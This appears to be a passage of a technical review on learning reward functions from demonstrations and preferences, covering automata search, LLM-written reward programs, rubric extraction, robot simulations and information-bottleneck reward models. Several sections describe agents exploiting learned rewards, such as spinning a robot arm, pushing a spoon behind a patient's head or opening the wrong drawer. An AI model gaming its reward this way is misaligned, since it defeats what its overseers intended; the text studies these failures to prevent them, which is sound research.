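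The robot in the experiment already had the rule about recharging and lava. From five demonstrations, the method found exactly the missing drying rule in about 95 seconds. Learning and evaluation used the same map.

### Weighing size against surprise

In later work the fixed list is gone. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, search over all automata that read a given set of colours. There are infinitely many of these, so the method, DISS for short, needs a penalty on length. It looks for the automaton that minimises

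size + θ · surprise

Size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton's states and arrows. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a causal-entropy demonstrator with this task would produce the demonstrations. Together they form a two-part code. Because DISS measures surprise in natural logarithms but size in bits, its θ = 1 corresponds to λ = 1.44 in the general recipe, which favours small automata slightly more than λ = 1 would.

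A small example shows what the penalty does. Take two automata for the robot, and ignore lava:

- The two-state automaton moves from "not charged" to "charged" on yellow.
- The three-state automaton moves from "dry" to "wet" on blue, from "wet" back to "dry" on brown, and from "dry" to "charged" on yellow. Yellow does nothing while the robot is wet.

Each arrow is described by its start state, colour and end state. With four colours, this takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits per arrow in the two-state automaton and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits in the three-state one. Each state needs one more bit to mark whether it is accepting. Leaving out the counts of states and arrows, the two-state automaton takes 4 + 2 = 6 bits for its one arrow and two states, and the three-state automaton takes 18 + 3 = 21 bits for its three arrows and three states. The two-state automaton therefore starts with a description 15 bits shorter.

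Suppose the demonstrator really follows the three-state rule, always succeeds, and picks at random among the routes that succeed. Both automata accept every demonstration. They differ in how surprising the demonstrations are, because the two-state automaton also expects routes on which the robot charges while wet. If a share f of the routes to the charger arrive dry, each demonstration costs log₂(1/f) fewer bits under the three-state automaton. With λ = 1, the results are:

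| Training map | Share arriving dry | Bits saved per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water | All | 0 | No number is enough |
| Some water, easy to avoid | 3/4 | 0.42 | 37 |
| Water on half the routes | 1/2 | 1 | 16 |
| Wind blows the robot into water at the start | 1/16 | 4 | 4 |

If a robot learned its task on the map without water and then moved to a building with a puddle in front of the charger, it would walk through the puddle and recharge while wet. The 2017 score, which ignores length, would favour the three-state automaton after one demonstration on any map with water, but it gives a tie on the map without water.

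### How the search proposes automata

There is no gradient to follow from one automaton to the next, so DISS turns the problem into one of learning from labelled examples. It repeats three steps:

1. A solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labelled runs collected so far, and DISS draws one, favouring small ones.
2. DISS works out how a demonstrator with that task would behave and finds the point where the real demonstrations are most out of line with it.
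3. It generates a run that leaves the demonstrated path at or near that point, and reverses the label that the current automaton gives it.

For example, suppose the current automaton requires only reaching yellow and avoiding red. In the demonstration, the robot slips into water and then detours to a brown tile, although a direct route to yellow was open. DISS generates the direct route, which the automaton counts as a success, and labels it a failure. The smallest automata that agree with this label may include a rule about drying off on brown. If the demonstrator instead did something that looks too risky, DISS takes a failed run that continues from that action and labels it a success. DISS usually keeps a new automaton only if the total improves, but it sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, it returns to one of the best automata so far.

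Both experiments used the same 8 × 8 grid, where wind pushed the robot down with probability 1/32. In one, DISS received a single unfinished demonstration and the rule about recharging and lava, and it found a highly probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it received two complete demonstrations and no rules. It learned the drying rule and, at round 15, that one tile colour makes a run fail permanently. It beat both a search through automata in order of size and a version of itself that chose the departure points at random.

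The researchers also helped the search by deleting white tiles from the labelled runs and merging repeated colours into one, which steers it away from automata that count steps. Even so, the learned automata differed from the true one in places. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that on this grid, with plans of 15 steps, the differences hardly affected behaviour, and some of the rival automata had exactly the same total. More generally, they note that if a grid contains no lava, nobody can learn from demonstrations on it that the robot should avoid lava. They never moved a learned automaton to a different grid, where such differences would begin to matter.

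### Rewards as Python programs

Automata work well when a task involves a few symbols. Programs can also measure distances and read text. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward as Python code from demonstrations alone.

The language model sees some expert runs and writes a first set of reward programs. An evolutionary search then improves them. It picks a program, favouring those with high fitness, and gives the language model the code along with examples that the program scores badly. The language model writes a corrected version, and the best programs survive to the next generation. Fitness measures how well a program separates expert states from other states:

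fitness(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a|s)) is the probability that a state came from the expert, given the program's reward r and the agent's policy π. In the simulated robot tasks, the researchers also trained an agent on the best program, added its runs to the other states, and searched again, ten times over.

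Fitness contains no penalty for length, and the prompts ask for general, modular code but not for short code. Sapora and colleagues credit the symbolic form with "implicit regularization", but the programs are short only by accident, and some aren't short. Their reward for setting a timer on an Android phone runs to about 220 lines. Some economy appeared anyway when one program had to cover many tasks. After the tenth generation, the language model wrote few new functions and mostly reused old ones.

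Their reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is much shorter, at 36 lines. It adds and subtracts multiples of sensor readings, and its comments justify the main terms by where the expert's readings usually lie. One comment describes a bonus for negative values of a reading, but the code lowers the reward when the reading is negative. The program's brevity did not prevent this mistake, but anyone who reads the code can find it, which would be nearly impossible in a neural network. A reward of this kind also describes how an expert's body moves under the present physics, so there is little reason to expect it to work for a heavier robot.

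The main tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". For each of 20 levels, the search used up to 16 expert runs, and the researchers kept the rest, nearly a thousand, for testing. With eight expert runs, the programs gave every expert state in the test runs a higher reward than every other state. The researchers then trained agents on the programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. The last column shows results for GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour. GAIL had 2,000 expert runs per level.

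| Task | True reward | Program | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door in a given place | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Agents trained on the programs sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, because the programs also rewarded partial progress, which makes learning easier. But in the matching-door task, agents trained on the program succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward, even though the program separated the test states perfectly.

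The failures Sapora and colleagues describe resemble the two-state automaton. When the task was to open two doors in a given order, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order. When the task was to move two balls into each other's rooms, it sometimes wrote one that gave reward for picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Both rewards are simpler than the intended one and fit the demonstrations. The remedy was to add a run labelled as a failure, such as one that opened the doors in the wrong order.

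None of these tests changed the task or the rules of the environment. BabyAI draws a new layout for each run, but the training and test runs came from the same generator. The phone test held out only about six expert runs, and its negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the Clock app could have told most of them apart from the expert runs. The robot tasks kept the same physics. Sapora and colleagues expect programs to be brittle when the task or environment does change. A small difference that breaks a hard-coded assumption could make a program fail completely, whereas a neural network often gets worse gradually.

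### Criteria distilled from preferences

People can write criteria for a helpful answer in ordinary language, though nobody can write a short program that recognises one. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extract such criteria from preference data without training any model. For each pair of answers, a language model writes criteria that explain the annotator's choice. A language model acting as judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the answer the annotator rejected, the criteria are revised by the language model, up to ten times.

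This produces a large pile of overlapping criteria. To choose among them, the method turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and looks for the set R with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|) )

The columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is the error allowed in each vector, here 0.5. The coding rate estimates the information needed to record the vectors to within that error. A single vector of length 1 has a rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The method adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gains become too small.

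Xie and colleagues call this compression, but their method maximises a code length, whereas a simplicity prior would minimise one. Maximising it suits the method's purpose of covering many different concerns with few criteria. A size cap and a stopping rule keep the set small.

The search stopped after 70 preference pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language model then grouped under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clear presentation. Xie and colleagues take this early stop as a sign that a compact set of rules governs human preferences. The coding rate formula could also explain it. If all vectors have length 1, n criteria with nothing in common have a coding rate of (n/2) ln(1 + 4/n), which never exceeds 2. At 60 criteria the rate is 1.94, and another unrelated criterion would add 0.001, half the minimum gain the method requires. So the search would stop at around this size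 even if people's preferences were far more varied.

With these criteria, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer. It scored 74.4% without them. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model built on the same base, scored 78.2% after training on 26 million pairs, so 80.9% is impressive for criteria learned from 70 pairs. However, a version of Skywork built on a different base scored 86.5%. The larger judge Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% with the learned criteria, slightly below its 83.2% with a prompt written by experts. It scored 79.1% with criteria drawn at random from the pile, so random criteria gave about half of the learned criteria's improvement over using none.

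This study did change the inputs between learning and testing. The criteria came from general conversations, and Xie and colleagues also tested them on other subjects using the RM-Bench benchmark. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. It rose by 2.0 on one of the two kinds of safety question and did not change on the other. So the criteria transferred, but they helped most on chat, the kind of data they came from. The study didn't compare short lists with long ones, so we can't tell from it whether brevity helped.

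Xie and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs of answers and fine-tuned a chatbot on them. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the chatbot's win rate rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after a correction for style. For a chatbot trained on Skywork's labels, the same correction lowered it from 55.1% to 50.3%. The criteria seem to have discouraged padding, probably more because one of them explicitly calls for concise wording than because the list is short.

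### A bonus for the shortest checklist

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, do reward brevity. They train two language models in turn. One writes a checklist for each prompt, and the other judges answers against it item by item. To train the checklist writer, they sample six checklists for a prompt and see which of them lead the judge to score the preferred answer higher. The rewards are:

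- −1 for a checklist that gets the preference wrong
- 1 for a checklist that gets it right
- 1.1 for the shortest checklist that gets it right, provided that the correct checklists have at least five items on average

The last condition stops the pressure to shorten checklists once short ones become typical. Without it, the writer could drift towards checklists with one or two items. Suppose four of the six checklists are correct and have 4, 6, 7 and 7 items. Their average is 6, so the four-item checklist earns the bonus. If they have 3, 4, 5 and 6 items, the average is 4.5 and none earns the bonus. An individual checklist can still be very short, since one with 2 items earns the bonus if the others have 6, 6 and 7.

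The bonus is small compared with the gap of 2 between the rewards for being right and wrong, so it mostly breaks ties. A checklist style that always produced the shortest list could be right about 5% less often and still earn the same average reward. The bonus also counts items, not words, so the writer can earn it by packing several demands into one item.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus, which makes this the most direct test of brevity in any of these studies. Average accuracy across ten benchmark scores was 73.1% with the bonus and 72.3% without it. The bonus raised seven of the scores and lowered three. The largest gain was 3.6 points, on a set of difficult chat comparisons, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, on a test of following detailed constraints. Jiang and colleagues call the effect consistent despite the three losses, and they give no error bars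 for the average difference of 0.8 points. The benchmarks differ from the training data, so they involve some distribution shift, but nobody measured whether the bonus helps more as the shift grows.

One example suggests how a shorter list could help. A user asks about the difference between birding and bird watching. A rival system's checklist includes conciseness, clear organisation and a neutral tone. An inaccurate answer wins by meeting most of these criteria, even though the judge marks it as inaccurate. The new system's checklist concentrates on whether the answer correctly addresses the question, and the accurate answer wins. The surface items act as spurious features, and a penalty on length gives the checklist's writer a reason to drop them, but it gives an equal reason to drop any item that matters only occasionally.

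Jiang and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection on 100 prompts. The answers chosen by two other reward models got worse beyond n = 8, while those chosen with the new checklists stayed close to the best available. This test did not include the version without the bonus, so the result may have nothing to do with brevity.

### The length hidden in the reader

The five headings and their checks from Xie and colleagues total roughly 4,000 characters, or 32,000 bits. The judge model that applies them has 8 billion parameters, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, about four million times the length of the criteria. The criteria can't produce a score without this model.

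Leaving the judge out of the count is legitimate when we compare lists for the same judge, because its length is the same for all of them. It plays the part that the programming language plays in Kolmogorov complexity. But the choice of judge matters enormously, as Xie and colleagues found when they gave the same criteria to different models. These are the accuracies on RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Without criteria | With criteria |
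|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 82.3% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 86.7% | 86.9% |

The two smallest judges are about the same size, but their accuracies with identical criteria differ by 35 points. Adding the criteria never raises a judge's accuracy by more than 7 points. Most of the information the judge uses was therefore already in its weights, so it is misleading to describe the result as a reward learned from 70 pairs.

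*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies a similar method to image generators, explicitly argues that the judge model already encodes human preferences and lacks only a structured way to apply them. On one set of human choices between images, adding criteria raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B from 67.2% to 70.2%. The much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 76.6% without criteria.

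Penalising the length of the criteria can't remove a bias in the judge. Suppose a checklist asks for a comprehensive answer and the judge tends to treat long answers as comprehensive. The single word "comprehensive" then produces a preference for length, and a shorter checklist could easily keep that word.

Programs and automata have less of this problem. Running a reward program in Python requires no judgement about what makes a good answer, so it gives the same score on any machine. An automaton needs only a sensor that reports colours, though somebody has to choose those colours beforehand. In GRACE, however, a language model proposes the programs, so "simple" in effect means easy for that model to generate. By this standard, a 200-line program that the model writes readily is simpler than a three-line program that it would never produce.

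When a reward is written as a list of criteria, changing the judge is a kind of shift. If a developer replaces the judge with a newer version, the reward changes even though the criteria stay the same.

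## Robot simulations in which accurate reward models fail once optimised

Unlike a reward program, a neural reward model has no readable rule, so engineers usually check how often it ranks held-out behaviour correctly. Robot simulations from 2022 showed that a model can do well on this check and still fail once optimised. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers knew the true reward and could see where each learned reward differed from it.

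### High accuracy and poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with its own reward, which served as the intended reward.

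The researchers first trained an expert on this true reward. They then recorded runs in which random actions replaced a share of the expert's actions, from none to all, and used the true reward to rank every pair of runs. With 40 runs this gave 780 comparisons, and with 324 runs it gave 52,326. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from the comparisons. Its training used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and stopped early once the loss on separate validation runs no longer fell. Finally, they trained an agent on the learned reward for 1 million steps. These are the results with the most comparisons:

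| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward gave the failed agent a higher score than the agent trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the failed agent scored 277 and the other scored 124, so poor training of the agents does not explain the failures. They were not goal misgeneralisation either, because the agents behaved in ways that the learned rewards scored highly.

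More comparisons raised success in Feeding from 6% with the smallest dataset to 60% with the largest. Success in Itch Scratching stayed near zero. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13 to −43.

These reward models were trained with weight decay, which is a mild stand-in for a simplicity penalty. The researchers did not compare agents across different strengths of weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped or hurt. They chose the strength using validation runs from the same source as the training runs, and those validation runs can't reveal errors that appear only in runs from other sources. In tests with noisy annotators, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5%.

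### A short rule that is wrong behind the head

The Feeding failure is the clearest example of how a simple rule can go wrong. Let y be the spoon's front-to-back position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, which along this line means a term of −|y|. The learned reward instead rose almost steadily with y.

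| Spoon position | y | True term, −\|y\| | Learned term, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, where the two terms are equal. The learned reward therefore ranked those runs accurately, but it rewarded the robot for pushing the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

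The wrong rule, signed distance, is also shorter than the correct one. It needs a single weight, while the absolute distance needs a slope that reverses at the mouth, which a network can produce by adding two ReLU units, one for y and one for −y. A simplicity penalty would therefore favour the signed distance. Tien and colleagues did not measure description length, so they did not show that the network learned the signed distance because it was shorter.

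Runs behind the head would correct the error if there were enough of them. Suppose the absolute distance takes 10 more bits to describe, and each comparison that includes such a run saves 1 bit. Ten of these comparisons would then be enough. If only one comparison in 10,000 included such a run, a designer would need about 100,000 comparisons in total, nearly twice as many as the largest dataset contains.

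Half Cheetah is a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. The reward learned from 780 comparisons still scored a poor agent above the expert, but the one learned from 52,326 scored the expert much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward. The agent trained on the second reward still ran badly, which they blame on the reinforcement learning.

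### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training an agent is a slow and incomplete way to test a reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If the way to A is later blocked, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

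They therefore proposed the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which compares two rewards directly. The first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are two states and an action, all drawn independently at random. Any shaping changes R(s, a, s′) and the average by opposite amounts, so it cancels. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and computes

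D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for rewards that are perfectly correlated, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under either reward's optimal policy as in the chosen set. If optimisation leads to transitions that the set lacks, no finite K exists, and even a small distance does not guarantee low regret.

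### Larger and smaller networks

Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance from the true reward twice, once on the states in the training runs and once on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning. The correlations in brackets follow from the formula for D.

| Hidden layers of reward model | Training states | States reached by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
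| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training states but had no correlation with it on the states that optimisation reached. Noisy labels had a similar but much weaker effect. When a simulated annotator made random errors on just under 3% of comparisons, the learned reward's distance from the true one fell from 0.165 to 0.136 on training states and rose from 0.130 to 0.164 on the states that optimisation reached.

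The network comparison has no error bars, and EPIC, the measure it uses, has a weakness. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it also evaluates impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can have almost any value on these moves because they never occur in training. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics, and it predicted agents' performance better. Some of the larger network's distance may therefore come from moves that no agent could make.

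The agents' performance gives less support for using small networks. With the largest dataset, performance in Feeding improved steadily as the reward model grew, while in Reacher it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks generally did worse. Shrinking the reward model is therefore not a reliable safeguard in these tasks. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies gave better gold scores among language-model reward models.

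### Removing inputs and adding them

The Reacher failure had a different cause. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and on how hard the motors work, but the reward model also received joint angles and joint speeds. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training runs, so the model gave it a small positive weight. An agent could collect a huge learned reward by folding the arm and spinning very fast.

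Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the agent's performance, and the agent did worse the more of them the researchers left in. The same step didn't help in Feeding, because the true reward uses one of the inputs, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

In Itch Scratching, the agent still failed after the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, enlarged the network and added data. A scratch counts only if the tool touches near the right spot, has moved far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. Performance improved greatly once the reward model received an extra input showing whether a scratch had just happened. The information behind this input was already available, but the input made the intended reward simpler because the rule now needed little more than one weight.

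Leaving a relevant input out of the reward model can make agents fail almost every time. In another Feeding test, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything relevant, and 4% when they left out information about the food. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilt the food. The 97% also shows that the 60% in the main results was not the upper limit for this task.

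Removing irrelevant inputs, shrinking the network and preferring shorter rules can all be called simplification, but their effects differ. Removing inputs stopped the spinning in Reacher and left the signed distance in place. Shrinking the network restricts every rule, including the intended one, and its effect varied with the task and the amount of data. Preferring shorter rules could remove the unnecessary speed weights in Reacher, but it would strengthen the error in Feeding.

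### Finding out which inputs matter

Sparse networks can learn to ignore some irrelevant inputs without being told which they are. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) kept only 20% of the connections from a reward model's inputs. Every 100 updates, their method removed the weakest fifth of these connections and added the same number where the training signal was strongest. They tested it on five simulated control tasks in which 70% or 90% of the inputs were random noise. In four tasks, it learned significantly faster than training with an L1 penalty.

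Most of these tests used noise unrelated to the task. When the noise inputs copied the distributions of real inputs, performance fell but stayed above that of the ordinary method. Sparsity in the reward model alone also performed clearly worse than sparsity in both the reward model and the agent. The speed inputs in Reacher are a harder case because they helped predict the preferences, so a sparsity penalty might well keep them.

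A person can supply the missing information in words. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a user demonstrates how a robot should carry a mug and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then lists which of 19 inputs matter. Training adds the penalty

λ · E| r(state with one irrelevant input changed) − r(state) |

This penalty has the same form as the general recipe for simplicity regularisation, but the instruction determines what it discourages. The penalty still worked when the language model's lists contained mistakes, whereas deleting the inputs did poorly. With demonstrations on a real robot arm, regret was 45% lower than for a model that received the instruction only as an extra input. The researchers calculated regret by choosing among recorded movements, so no agent had the chance to search for errors in the reward.

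### Better comparisons and stated reasons

Another remedy is to choose comparisons that distinguish between the possible rewards. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents in the recorded runs usually stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can also calm the water by standing still anywhere.

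The method keeps a ranked list of runs. It picks the new run whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's weights, then asks the annotator for enough comparisons to place it. The run's position implies which run the annotator would prefer when comparing it with any other on the list. With 300 questions each, this method achieved an average return of 17.7 in a task with lava, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Both methods failed in a task where the agent had to find a door.

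Over 25 repetitions, the new method failed twice and the ordinary one six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The ordinary method needed about ten times as much data to become equally consistent. Chen and colleagues kept annotators' errors rare, but one error in a ranked list can affect many of the preferences inferred from it.

Collecting comparisons from the agent's own behaviour is not always enough to prevent these failures. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues ranked ten new runs from the current agent and retrained both the reward model and the agent, but performance stayed poor. They also tried penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution, as estimated by a separate network, but the agent did even worse because it could exploit that network's errors too.

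Annotators can also say why they prefer a run. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, represent each run, task and reason as a vector. The reward is the product of the run's vector φ and the task's vector θ. Their method splits φ into a part along the reason's vector ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

Training requires the part along ψ to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to give both runs the same reward.

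In the main test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models using camera images correctly ranked pairs of picking runs after the swap.

| Training tasks | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking only | 17% | – |
| Picking and pushing | 17% | 71% |
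| Four tasks | 53% | 96% |

In two of the four tasks the larger cube was blue, so the additional tasks were informative even without reasons. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on picking from 54% to 78%. Removing the constraint on the remainder lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87% to 73%, so indicating which feature matters is not enough if the model can still use others.

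These are large gains, but the experiments were all simulated, and a program generated both the preferences and the reasons. The method assumes that each reason fully explains the choice. People's reasons often don't, and the method would build those mistakes into the reward.

### Visual reward models in 2026

Robots now learn from much larger reward models that score video against an instruction, and these can fail in a similar way. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using a recent reward model called Robometer. Before this training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time.

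In simulation, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

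The explanation is that optimisation with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each run by e^(r/β) and rescales. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, but the average over all runs was only 0.32 because most failures achieved little. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though the reward model ranked them in the right order. Luo and colleagues applied this rule in nine studies, and it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would become more common in all of them. They made seven of these predictions before training.

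The repair removes an irrelevant input by having the simulator put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started after each run. The simulator then renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points with no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

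Adding examples of failure to a reward model's training data can help too. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that robot reward models overrate signs of progress because their training data includes too little bad behaviour. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested this by adding failed runs to the training data of Robometer, a reward model, and then training a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the versions trained on added failures, depending on where the failures came from. In the cup-stacking task, the original model gave about half the full score before any cup had moved, and training the robot with it reduced success from 45% to 5%.

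More failures did not always improve the reward model. When trained with 20 of the robot's own runs per task, the model scored worse on a held-out test than when trained with none, though longer training may have been the cause. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the held-out scores were also only weakly correlated with the robot's later success. The correlation was 0.40 for scores on ranking runs and 0.24 for scores on detecting success, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

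## Language-model reward models trained with an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck lets a reward model discard irrelevant information without anyone having to identify it first. The model scores each answer from a narrow internal summary, which is trained to predict the annotators' choices, with a penalty on any other information it holds. This is useful for language models because they represent an answer as thousands of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them mean. A robot's reward model may have only a dozen inputs, so an engineer can go through them and delete the ones that don't matter.

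### From mutual information to a training loss

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits of information that A provides about B. It is zero when the two are independent. If an annotator chooses the first and second answers in a pair equally often, and some feature of the pair always reveals which one was chosen, the mutual information between the feature and the choice is 1 bit.

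Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, brought the bottleneck to reward models for chatbots. Let X be the answers, Y the annotator's pick and S the summary. The aim is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The first term measures how well the summary predicts the pick. The second measures what the summary holds about the answers beyond what the pick reveals, and β sets the price of each such bit. Nobody can compute either term directly, so the derivation replaces them with bounds:

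1. The summary depends only on the answers, so I(X; S | Y) equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y), which is at most I(X; S). Penalising I(X; S) instead is therefore slightly stricter.
2. I(S; Y) equals a constant plus the average log-probability of the pick given the summary. The true probabilities are unknown, but any substitute gives a lower average, so it provides a lower bound. With the Bradley–Terry formula as the substitute, this is the ordinary preference loss with its sign reversed.
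3. I(X; S) is the average KL divergence between the summaries of one answer, p(s|x), and the summaries of all answers together. The second distribution is also unknown. Putting a fixed prior r(s) in its place can only raise the average, which gives an upper bound.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training then maximises

log P(w preferred to l) − β [ KL(p(s|w) ‖ r) + KL(p(s|l) ‖ r) ]

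The language model outputs a mean μ and a variance v for each coordinate of the summary, which usually has 128 coordinates. Training draws the summary at random from those normal distributions, and a small network turns it into a reward. The randomness is essential because a number stored with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. The prior r is a standard normal distribution, so the penalty for one coordinate is ½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v). A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every answer carries no information and has a penalty of zero. One with mean 2 and variance 0.25 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

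### Bits per answer and bits in the rule

The bottleneck penalty counts bits for each answer, roughly the number needed to send the noisy summary to someone who knows only the prior. It does not count the bits needed to describe the reward function, including the network that computes the summary. A two-part code does count the bits that describe the rule, once rather than for each answer.

Description length and the information bottleneck can rank rewards in opposite orders. Counting the words in an answer takes one line of code, while a program that checks proofs written in English would be enormous, so description length favours a reward equal to the word count over a reward for valid proofs. The bottleneck favours the proof reward, which needs only one bit per answer (valid or not), while the exact word count needs about ten bits if lengths are spread evenly up to a thousand words.

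The bottleneck also does not distinguish wanted features from unwanted ones. Recording a feature lowers the training loss if the bits it saves in predicting picks exceed β times the bits it takes to store. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a dangerous error, and annotators always reject it when the other answer has none. Exactly one answer has an error in 1.98% of pairs. If the model could otherwise predict the pick in those pairs no better than chance, recording errors saves 0.0198 bits per comparison. Storing the feature takes H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per answer, or 0.162 per pair, so recording it lowers the training loss when β is below 0.12. The table repeats this calculation for three other invented features, with half of all answers counted as long.

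| Feature | Bits saved per pair | Bits stored per pair | Pays if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, if the longer answer wins 73% of the time | 0.079 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Length, if the longer answer wins 90% of the time | 0.266 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Dangerous error in 1 answer in 100 | 0.020 | 0.162 | 0.12 |
| Dangerous error in 1 answer in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

At β = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, exactly recording the strong length cue or the more common error improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, but exactly recording the weak length cue or the rarer error does not. A real network can store features partially and in combination, so its cut-offs will be less sharp. But the example shows both ways the method can go wrong. It keeps a spurious feature that predicts the picks well enough, and it can lose an intended feature that rarely matters in training.

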